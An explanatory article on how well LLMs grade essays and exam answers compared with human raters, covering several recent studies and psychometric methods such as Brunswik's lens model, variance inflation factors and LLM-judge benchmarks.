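RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a small test that meets all three conditions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with people without special training in the subject. GPT-4.1 received one prompt with the task, the rubric and the response. The people used the same rubric, and separate experts had already provided the reference scores. Dev and colleagues measured mean absolute error as a percentage of the scoring range.

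One test used argumentative essays by American school students, which experts had scored from 1 to 6. Three administrative assistants took a training module and graded 47 essays each. Their average error was about 16% of the scoring range. GPT-4.1's was 3 percentage points lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The other test used 48 answers that an older LLM had written to specialised biology questions. Three biologists with doctorates graded the answers, as did three research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college course in biology. The assistants' error averaged 18.7%, against 13.4% for GPT-4.1. The gap was statistically significant, but it shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant after Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders. That adjustment is hard to interpret because every grader is either a person or an LLM, so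 it can't separate the effect of being an LLM from the effect of being a particular grader. It probably amounts to comparing GPT-4.1 with just one of the assistants.

Three people in each test are too few to show how non-experts in general would do, and Dev and colleagues call this part of their work a preliminary pilot. But they estimate that GPT-4.1 was also more than a thousand times cheaper, which would be a good reason to consider using it instead of untrained graders even if the two were equally accurate.

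Other models and prompts did much worse. With the same kind of prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 26% on the biology answers, compared with 18.7% for the research assistants. Its error fell to 16% when it checked each required item in a separate request. On the essays, GPT-4o had the lowest error of the five main models, at 12%, but its error rose to 33% after software tried to optimise its prompt on artificial examples.

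### Taking the place of a trained rater

Another way to compare LLMs with people is to replace one rater in a group with an LLM. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, using 631 German answers by university students. In the economics tasks, students argued about matters such as a pilots' strike. In the medical tasks, they worked through cases such as a toddler's ear infection. Two to five trained raters, who were student assistants in economics and doctoral students in medicine, had scored each answer.

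The eight tasks had 103 criteria in total, including an overall score for each task. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a clear conclusion or named the most likely diagnosis. To protect the students' data, Baumartz and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers. The 15 models included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS and several versions of Qwen. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It works with more than two raters and with missing scores.

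For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one human rater without lowering alpha. This is a best case, because Baumartz and colleagues tried 20,464 replacements, almost 200 per criterion, and only 14.6% of them kept alpha at least as high as before. With so many attempts, some would probably succeed by luck, and the study picked out the successful combinations using the same answers it used to judge success. A university that wants to use an LLM has to choose a model and prompt in advance.

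The human raters also often disagreed with each other, which made them easier to replace. In the task on nudging people to save energy, their alpha for whether an answer reached a conclusion was 0.035, hardly better than chance. Alpha was at least tentatively acceptable for only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. Replacing a rater who disagrees with the others can raise alpha even if the LLM scores badly, and Baumartz and colleagues point out that the replaced rater may have been the only one who was right. Replacing two raters worked for 93 criteria, but part of the agreement was between the LLMs, which tended to agree with each other more than people did.

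Baumartz and colleagues also used the Alternative Annotator Test, which is closer to the fair comparison described above. It leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the LLM or that rater better matches the remaining raters. The LLM gets an allowance, here 0.15, because it costs less than a skilled person, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. At least one combination passed for 90 of the 103 criteria, and about 42% of all combinations tested passed. The 42% pass rate is presumably higher than 14.6% partly because of the allowance. An LLM that passes is an acceptable substitute for a human rater given its lower cost, but it may not match the other raters better than a person does.

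A model trained for one narrow task has sometimes done better than every human rater in a group. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) collected almost 50,000 answers to a common creativity test, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. They compared three systems with trained human raters:

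- OCSAI, a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on 27,000 answers that people had scored for creativity
- CLAUS, an older and smaller language model fine-tuned for the same purpose
- GPT-4, with a short definition of creativity and no examples

Their correlations with the average human score were 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for CLAUS.

For the five datasets with at least three human raters, Saretzki and colleagues computed how strongly each rater's scores, human or machine, correlated with the group's total. OCSAI had the highest correlation in two datasets and the lowest in one. When it received English translations of the answers, it never had the highest and had the lowest in two. GPT-4 never had the highest, but it had the lowest in only one, and its average correlation of 0.74 equalled the average among the human raters alone. CLAUS had the lowest in four.

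So OCSAI could rank answers about as well as a trained rater, at least in some of these datasets. Its correlation with human scores varied by object, from 0.43 for car tyres in one study to 0.91 for bricks in another. The comparison also doesn't account for severity. OCSAI gave consistently lower scores for some objects, including bricks, so it could rank uses for a brick very well and still score them too low relative to uses for a pen.

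### Marking at three universities

The least favourable results come from OpRaise, a project of ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The assignments had all counted towards students' degrees and already had official marks out of 100. According to the University of Cambridge, they came from only 125 volunteers, so many share an author.

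Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608. The table shows the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks, which did about as well as the best single model at each university. The last column gives the standard deviation of the human marks, which is the typical (root-mean-square) error that would result from giving every assignment its university's average mark.

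| University | QWK | Rank correlation | Same degree class as the human mark | Typical error | Typical error if everyone got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.68 | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 0.42 | 0.48 | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34 | 0.39 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |

ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment* describes the accuracy as only moderate at best. Even that may be generous outside Cambridge, where the LLMs improved only slightly on the average mark. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the human marks were in the 60s, the range for an upper second-class degree. Giving every assignment a 65 would therefore have matched the human degree class about as often as the three LLMs did together. The LLMs' rank correlations show that they had some ability to tell better assignments from worse ones, but they made little use of it in the marks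 they gave.

The LLMs' marks were too close to the middle of the scale, which was part of the problem. Where two human marks differed by 10 points, the LLMs' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The combined LLM marks were 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too low for first-class work. Luck in the human marks explains some of this, as in Sunkavalli's comparison of strong and weak essays, but it can't easily explain all of it. The LLMs' marks were 46% to 83% as spread out as the human marks. A perfect grader's marks would also be less spread out than noisy human marks, but for their spread to be only 46% of the human spread, the reliability of the human marks would have to be as low as 0.21.

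The LLMs predicted the official marks poorly, but we can't tell whether a second human marker would have done better, because each assignment had only its official mark. Corsi and colleagues therefore turned to older research, in which the correlations between two markers on compulsory psychology courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The LLMs' result at Cambridge is within that range, and the other two are near or below its lower end. But the older figures come from different students, assignments and markers. If the reliability of the official marks at Manchester Metropolitan were 0.5, even a perfect measure of quality would have a typical error of about 8 points there, so much of the LLMs' 10.5-point error might come from unreliability in the official marks.

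The same uncertainty makes the models' agreement with each other hard to interpret. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their mistakes, which would explain why averaging them didn't help much. But an unusual official mark would also make all three models look wrong in the same direction. Having several people re-mark some of these assignments would help to separate the two explanations.

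The three models usually marked lower than people, by 0.8 to 4.2 points on average. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covered a paper that found the opposite. Sunkavalli found that, among 12 LLMs grading the same essays, some tended to mark higher than people and others lower, so neither tendency seems to hold for LLMs in general.

### Why the results differ

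Whether LLM graders come closer to expert scores than human graders do depends largely on who the human graders are. The administrative assistants in RAND's test were easier to match than the trained raters of English school essays in Sunkavalli's study, whom even the best LLM mostly failed to match. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the graders' expertise may not fully explain the difference in results. Sunkavalli's result is still more relevant than RAND's to a school that already has trained markers.

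The task matters as well. Checking whether an answer names a diagnosis is a narrower task than marking a psychology essay out of 100. This fits the results in physics, where LLM marking worked best when the marks depended on explicit, observable features. But a narrow criterion can still be unclear. In the German study, trained raters could hardly agree on whether some answers had a conclusion.

A longer rubric doesn't necessarily help either. Corsi and colleagues tested each model with no rubric, with short descriptions of the grade boundaries and with the university's full rubric. The full rubric didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. In RAND's test, a more detailed rubric written by an LLM made little difference on the school essays and slightly increased most models' errors on the biology answers. In physics, by contrast, correct worked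 solutions substantially reduced the errors. Perhaps information about what a correct answer contains helps LLMs more than further descriptions of good work do, but none of these studies tested that directly.

Differences between universities are hard to interpret because the assignments differed too. The Cambridge work came from supervised exams, the Manchester Metropolitan work was coursework and Nottingham's was a mixture, according to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026). Corsi and colleagues found that the type of assessment did not predict the size of the errors within a university. They also found that Manchester Metropolitan's wider range of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap between its larger errors and Cambridge's. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the way people marked the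 work.

The choice of model and prompt can change the result. Across 27 prompts, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. A prompt's rank at one university was a poor predictor of its rank at another, with correlations ranging from −0.61 to 0.53 and a median near zero. Some of that instability is probably chance, because the comparison used only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham. For the same reason, a department that tested prompts on a few dozen marked essays could easily pick the wrong one.

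## How can a grader match the scores better and still judge differently?

Students who argue well usually write well too. A grader that mostly rewards language will therefore give high scores to many of the same essays as a grader that mostly rewards argument. The language-focused grader can even match the experts' scores better than a person who weighs the two qualities exactly as the experts do, if it is more consistent than that person.

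### Two qualities, two sets of weights

Suppose that every essay has a level of argument, A, and a level of language, L. Both are standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate 0.7. The experts want argument to count four times as much as language, so their intended score is 0.8A + 0.2L. The LLM reverses these weights and uses 0.2A + 0.8L. The weights are invented for this example.

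The variance of a weighted total is the sum of the squared weights plus twice their product times the correlation. It is the same for both graders:

0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.904

For the covariance, multiply each part of one total by each part of the other. The products of A with A and of L with L count in full, and the mixed products count 0.7 times:

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.32 + 0.476 = 0.796

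The correlation between the two totals is 0.796 / 0.904, or 0.88. More than half of the 0.796 covariance (0.476) exists only because argument and language are correlated in these essays.

The experts and the LLM can still disagree badly about one student. If her argument is one standard deviation above average and her language is one below, the experts' total is +0.6 and the LLM's is −0.6. If both qualities follow a normal curve, only about 1% of essays here have a gap of at least two standard deviations between argument and language, so these disagreements hardly affect the correlation.

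### Random error

So far, neither grader has made random errors. Real scores also depend on things like fatigue. If a grader's scores have a reliability of 0.6, 40% of their variance is random error. This error adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with the error-free total, so the correlation between the scores and that total is the square root of the reliability.

Take a human who uses the experts' weights with a reliability of 0.6, and give the LLM a reliability of 0.95. Their correlations with the experts' error-free total are:

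- human: √0.6 = 0.77
- LLM: 0.88 × √0.95 = 0.86

So the LLM does better with the weights reversed. With these reliabilities, it does better whenever the correlation between its error-free total and the experts' is above √(0.6 / 0.95), or about 0.79.

Nobody can observe an error-free total, so a real study might compare both graders with the scores of one other expert. If that expert also has a reliability of 0.6, both correlations shrink by the same factor, to 0.60 for the human and 0.66 for the LLM. The LLM would seem to agree with an expert better than a second expert does. Averaging the scores of two such humans removes this advantage, because the average has a reliability of 0.75 and correlates 0.87 with the error-free total, slightly more than the LLM does.

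Some research supports the assumption that an LLM adds less random error. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites findings that people often judged inconsistently, and more so when they had more information to combine, while LLMs were often more consistent at labelling data. But a figure like 0.95 is plausible only for repeated runs of one model with one prompt. Song and colleagues, who also counted disagreements between LLMs and differences between tasks, found that a single LLM score was less reliable than a single human one. A consistent bias, such as always marking down essays on a certain topic, would also make an LLM's scores match the experts' less closely without lowering the 0.95 figure.

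### A different set of essays

Suppose the same two graders now mark essays in which argument and language are unrelated, as might happen if students with weak arguments started using software to polish their prose. The graders' weights stay the same, and so does the variance of their random error, which is 0.603 for the human and 0.048 for the LLM.

The variance of each error-free total is now 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and their covariance is only 0.32. They correlate 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. Adding the random error gives:

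- human: √(0.68 / (0.68 + 0.603)) = 0.73
- LLM: 0.47 × √(0.68 / (0.68 + 0.048)) = 0.45

The human's figure falls a little because the essays' true totals vary less while the error stays the same size. The LLM's figure falls by almost half. The table gives some values in between.

| Correlation of argument with language | Error-free totals with each other | Human with experts' total | LLM with experts' total |
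|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The human and the LLM are equally good when argument and language correlate at about 0.5. Neither grader changed between the rows, so the 0.86 depended on the population of essays as well as on the LLM. Someone who measured 0.86 in one population would have no grounds for expecting it in another.

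The correlation can even become negative, for example when a school uses the LLM only for borderline essays. The experts would give these essays nearly the same total, so the ones with better arguments must have worse language. Once the correlation is below about −0.47, the LLM's error-free total tends to order the essays in reverse.

### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists have studied this problem since long before LLMs. The lens model of Egon Brunswik, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace back to an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, describes how someone judges a thing they can't observe directly. On one side is the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather, and on the other is the person's judgement. Between them are the cues, such as today's temperature, which are only imperfect signs of the criterion. Three kinds of correlation matter:

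- The *ecological validity* of a cue is its correlation with the criterion.
- The *utilisation* of a cue is its correlation with the judgement.
- *Achievement* is the correlation between the judgement and the criterion.

For an LLM grader, the criterion would be the expert score and the cues would be features of the essay. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) shows from Brunswik's writings that he expected achievement to be fairly high even when each cue was only weakly related to the criterion and to the judgment. The cues can stand in for one another, which he called vicarious functioning. This helps people judge well when a cue is missing or misleading, but it also means that high achievement doesn't reveal which cues a judge relied on.

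In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published an equation that splits achievement into parts. It requires two linear regressions, one that predicts the criterion from the cues and one that predicts the judgements from the same cues:

achievement = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the criterion and its predicted values, so it measures how well the cues can predict the criterion. R<sub>s</sub> is the same correlation for the judgements and is high if the judge applies a linear rule consistently. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, and is positive if, for example, the experts and the LLM both reward an original idea that none of the cues captures.

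In the calculation above, G is 0.88, R<sub>e</sub> is 1 and R<sub>s</sub> is √0.95. The second term is zero, which leaves 0.86. When argument and language became unrelated, G fell to 0.47, although neither grader's weights changed. A high G therefore doesn't prove that two graders weigh the cues alike.

G can also be negative. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied Tucker's equation to language models judging the authorship of 300 short chat messages. For versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus trained further after pretraining, G was between −0.49 and −0.61, so these models tended to use the cues in the wrong direction. Testing a regression on the data used to fit it overstates its accuracy. In this study, R<sub>e</sub> fell from 0.56 to 0.40 under cross-validation, which uses separate data for fitting and testing.

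Brunswik also saw that results depend on the population. He wanted psychologists to sample situations as they occur in a person's life, which he called representative design, because varying each cue separately destroys the natural correlations between cues. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) describes a study in which an assistant stopped a student at random moments of her day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The real size correlated 0.70 with the size of the image on her retina across 93 objects, but only 0.14 among the 59 objects larger than 10 cm.

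A person who judged size by the retinal image alone would have looked fairly accurate in the full sample but nearly useless among the larger objects. The student's estimates correlated about 0.99 with real size in the full sample and 0.95 among the larger objects, evidently because she took distance into account. An LLM grader would need to keep matching experts after a similar change of sample before anyone could rule out that its match depends on a correlation like the one between argument and language.

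### Models that outpredict the people they copy

The calculation also relied on consistency making up for other faults. Goldberg (1970) tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man*, using the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then classified the patients with the regression instead.

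These models of the psychologists correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. The difference is small, but 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better. The task should have favoured the psychologists, since clinical lore held that the diagnosis depended on complex patterns among the scores, which a linear model can't represent.

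Tucker's equation explains the result. A linear model applies its rule perfectly, so its R<sub>s</sub> is 1. The second term disappears and its achievement is G × R<sub>e</sub>. The model does better than the person if:

G × R<sub>e</sub> × (1 − R<sub>s</sub>) > C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

The left side is the gain from consistency, and the right side is the loss of any valid judgement that doesn't fit a linear rule. With Goldberg's averages, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The psychologists had some skill that the models didn't capture, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than that skill raised it.

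The method therefore needs a judge whose linear rule has some validity, who applies it inconsistently, and who has little skill beyond that rule. Camerer concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the method brings a slight improvement under almost any realistic conditions. It didn't help with the average judgment of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. That average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of it correlated 0.33.

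Goldberg's models weighted the evidence the same way as the people they copied. An LLM grader uses its own weights, so his result explains how consistency can help but not how the wrong weights can do so little harm.

### Why wrong weights can predict well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test of linear models with random weights. A linear model is "improper" if its weights don't come from fitting the criterion. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan standardised the cues, made each one count in the right direction, and drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five earlier studies. The table gives the correlations with the criterion, averaged over judges or sets of weights where there were several.

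| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
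| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than both in every study. Apparently the judges contributed little beyond knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, though that is a lot to know. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding cues and bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

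Dawes's result requires each cue to predict in the same direction, at least approximately, whatever the values of the other cues. A feature that improves good essays and spoils weak ones would break this condition. So would an LLM that gives a cue the wrong sign, for example by rewarding padding that experts penalise. The size of the difference in weights also matters. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated, whereas the four-to-one weights in the essay example gave only 0.47.

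Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy equal weights lose when the cues are standardised and uncorrelated and the ideal weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing a weight β with 0.5 loses (β − 0.5)² of the criterion's variance. Wainer put the expected loss at 1/96 per cue, but he forgot to divide by the width of the interval; the correct figure is 1/48. Pijl and Nijsse pointed out the error in a 1977 Dutch note, *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*. With three cues, the loss is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest.

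Equal weights would also be fairly safe in the essay example. An error-free grader that counted argument and language equally would correlate 0.97 with the experts' total in the first set of essays and 0.86 in the second. Reversing the weights is a much larger mistake, and Wainer's theorem doesn't cover it.

Wainer cites a 1938 proof by Samuel Wilks that, with enough positively correlated cues, almost any weights give the same predictions. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria that all correlate 0.7 with each other. The experts give the first five a weight of 0.8 each and the last five 0.2 each, and the LLM does the opposite. Their error-free totals correlate 0.97, compared with 0.88 when there were only two criteria. So a long rubric can make it harder to tell from the totals that a grader has different priorities.

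Wainer recommends equal weights only to people who are "interested solely in prediction". Pijl and Nijsse predicted which type of secondary school Dutch pupils would reach, and found that equal weights usually lost little accuracy. If equal weights predict almost as well, they argue, it is very doubtful that regression weights show whether intelligence or a language test matters more.

### The right weights and a poor match

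In the essay example, the human shares the experts' priorities but matches their scores less well than a grader who doesn't. Marking too harshly or too leniently can have the same effect, as with Grader A, which ordered five essays correctly but marked each one 10 points too high. An LLM that used the experts' weights without random error, but marked every essay one standard deviation too low, would have a quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.67. The LLM with reversed weights has a QWK of 0.86 on the first set of essays if its average score is right.

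Researchers who ranked these two LLMs by QWK would choose the one that weights the criteria wrongly, even though the other's only fault is easy to correct. Averaging several ratings also reduces random error, but it requires more grading. The average of five humans with the experts' weights would correlate 0.94 with the error-free total on the first set of essays. Averaging repeated runs of the LLM with reversed weights could not raise its correlation above 0.88 on that set, or above 0.47 on the second.

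## Do LLM graders score the criteria of a rubric separately?

LLM graders often separate the criteria of a rubric only weakly. In several studies, an LLM's scores for different criteria were so strongly correlated that one score gave almost the same information as the whole set. But the averaged scores of trained human raters can be just as strongly correlated, and some LLM graders have distinguished between criteria.

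### Testing the structure of a set of scores

Suppose the teacher and the LLM that graded the essay about the main street also grade five others. Essay 1 is the original.

| Essay | Teacher: argument, evidence, language | LLM: argument, evidence, language | Total from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
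| 5 | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 5, 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 8 |

The totals are identical, so every measure would show perfect agreement between them. Six essays are far too few for real research but enough to show how the tests work. The simplest test is a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of criteria.

| Pair of criteria | Teacher | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and evidence | 0.35 | 0.94 |
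| Argument and language | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Evidence and language | 0.04 | 0.91 |

A correlation matrix can't show why scores move together. Students who use good evidence may also write better, or the score on one criterion may influence the score on another (a halo effect). The LLM's correlation of 0.91 between evidence and language scores looks suspicious only because the teacher's scores on the same essays showed almost no correlation between the two.

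A variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how redundant one criterion is given all the others. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance in that criterion's scores that a regression on the other criteria explains. The VIF is 15.4 for the LLM's argument scores (R² = 0.935) and 3.3 for the teacher's. Researchers often treat values above 5 as a warning. When the VIF is high, they also can't reliably use a regression to tell which criterion is responsible for a prediction, because the criteria rarely vary separately.

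Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between criterion scores. A criterion's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. In principal component analysis, a related method, one component accounts for 96% of the variance in the LLM's standardised scores. For the teacher's scores, the largest component accounts for 62% and the next for 32%. Neither method shows what a factor or component represents, so the LLM's one component could be quality, fluency or length.

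The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. The Kaiser criterion keeps only components that account for more variance than a single criterion does. The teacher's second component just misses this threshold, so her scores have one dimension, like the LLM's. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) applied the rule to reviews of feedback for students and got four factors from 200 human reviews and six from 2,000 LLM reviews. The researchers settled on five for both. The different sample sizes make the comparison weak, but the LLM's scores evidently had more than one factor.

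The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, compares correlations across graders as well as within them. Two graders' scores for the same criterion should correlate more strongly than scores for different criteria do, whether those come from two graders or from one. In the example, the average correlations are:

- same criterion, different graders: 0.83
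- different criteria, different graders: 0.70
- different criteria, both from the LLM: 0.93

The LLM fails because 0.93 exceeds 0.83. Its evidence score also correlates more strongly with the teacher's score for argument (0.84) than with her score for evidence (0.79). Someone who checked only the match on each criterion would have seen correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 and might have concluded that the LLM could diagnose weak evidence. If two graders share a bias, however, it will look like agreement about the criterion in the matrix.

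Measurement invariance asks whether scores relate to the construct in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it for LLMs that take human psychological tests, but the definition also works for graders. Their model is:

score = intercept + loading × construct + noise

Under full invariance, essays with the same true quality of evidence have the same distribution of evidence scores whether a person or an LLM grades them. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. An LLM that marks every essay one point too low would satisfy metric invariance but not full invariance. Researchers usually fit the model to the human and LLM scores and check whether the parameters differ. Equal parameters would not prove that the scores measure the intended construct, since people and LLMs might both give higher scores to more fluent essays.

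*Rating the Raters* compared scales estimated separately from human and LLM ratings of hate speech in online comments. The two scales put the comments in a similar order. They also spaced the milder items, such as disrespect and insult, similarly, but they diverged at the severe end. The same numerical gap between two comments could therefore mean different things on the two scales.

### Three LLMs marking computer science

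Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed 3,041 exam and coursework answers by 79 students at a Spanish university. Instructors had given each answer a grade from 0 to 10 and a comment. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite graded the same answers with the instructors' ideal answers as a guide. In a single output, each model gave a total, a comment and separate scores for coverage and accuracy, reasoning, and terminology. (A fourth score, for transfer of learning, was only yes or no, and Zhao and colleagues left it out of this analysis.)

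The models' totals correlated 0.79 to 0.82 with the instructors' grades. But their separate scores correlated 0.82 to 0.99 with each other.

| Model | Correlation of total with instructors | VIF, coverage | VIF, reasoning | VIF, terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.81 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-flash | 0.79 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.82 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 7.1 |

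A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 44.6 means the other two scores explain about 98% of the variance in Qwen's coverage score. The coverage score alone correlated 0.78 to 0.80 with the instructors' grades, so the other two added little to the agreement with those grades. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three scores largely measure a single construct.

Because DeepSeek's three scores were largely redundant, a regression predicting the instructors' grades from them gave terminology a coefficient of −0.12, as if instructors penalised correct terminology. On its own, the terminology score correlated 0.65 with their grades, but the regression used only the small part of it that was independent of the coverage and reasoning scores. Anyone who infers a grader's priorities from such coefficients will have the same problem.

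The study's main limitation is that the instructors didn't score the criteria separately. If they had, their scores might have shown similar correlations, because the answers averaged only about 540 characters and a student who doesn't understand a concept will probably cover little of it, reason badly about it and misuse its terms. A correlation of 0.99 still seems too high for two different qualities, but the data aren't enough to tell how much lower the true correlation is.

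The instructors and the LLMs both wrote comments, so these can be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues used keywords to find comments that pointed out a misconception.

| Comments that mention a misconception | Instructors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 15% | 5% to 7% |
| Answers that instructors graded 0 to 2 | 31.5% | 5% to 7% |

On the weakest answers, 60% to 77% of the LLMs' comments suggested improvements and 47% to 57% included praise. Instructors suggested improvements in 3% of cases and included praise in 23%. So an LLM could give a low score for roughly the right answer without telling the student what she had misunderstood.

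Some of the overall gap may be due to length, since the instructors averaged 59 words and the LLMs 23 to 28. But length can't easily explain the larger gap on weak answers, where instructors tended to write less. Keywords such as "incorrect" are also a crude measure, and nobody independently established which answers contained misconceptions.

### Rankings of AI models

Similar problems affect benchmarks that use LLMs to compare other LLMs. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks models by their answers to 500 difficult user questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In this study, the judge rated the two answers against each other on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B,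 all much older than today's strongest models.

Feuer and colleagues introduced two measures. "Schematic adherence" is the share of variance in the overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores can explain. They computed it in three steps:

1. Predict the verdict as a weighted sum of the five criterion scores.
2. Repeat the prediction with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way.
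3. Take the higher R².

The criteria left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek. QwQ and DeepSeek did better when they reasoned before answering. Adding the squares and products explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance.

These figures may exaggerate how far the judges ignored the rubric. The prompt required the judges to decide for each question how much each criterion should count, so a single set of weights would not fit even a judge that followed the prompt perfectly. Software also failed to extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the settings where it did worst, and recorded them as ties.

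The other measure, "psychometric validity", combines three statistics for each criterion:

- Cronbach's alpha, α, is high if scores for the criterion are consistent across questions. It becomes (α − 0.70) / 0.25.
- The cross-loading ratio, CLR, compares the criterion's loading on its own factor with its strongest loading on another. It becomes CLR − 1.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, HTMT, compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them. It becomes 1 − HTMT / 0.85.

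Feuer and colleagues limit each result to the range from 0 to 1. They take the harmonic mean of the CLR and HTMT results, which is low if either is low, and average it with the result for α. They then multiply this average by the share of judgments that contained a usable score, and average the products over the criteria.

A hypothetical criterion with an α of 0.90, a CLR of 1.5 and an HTMT of 0.68 would get results of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. The harmonic mean of 0.50 and 0.20 is 0.29, so the criterion's validity is (0.80 + 0.29) / 2, or about 0.54. If a tenth of the scores were missing, the validity would be 0.49. A judge that didn't separate the criteria at all could still get up to 0.50 under this formula for being consistent, so a middling value is weak evidence of separation.

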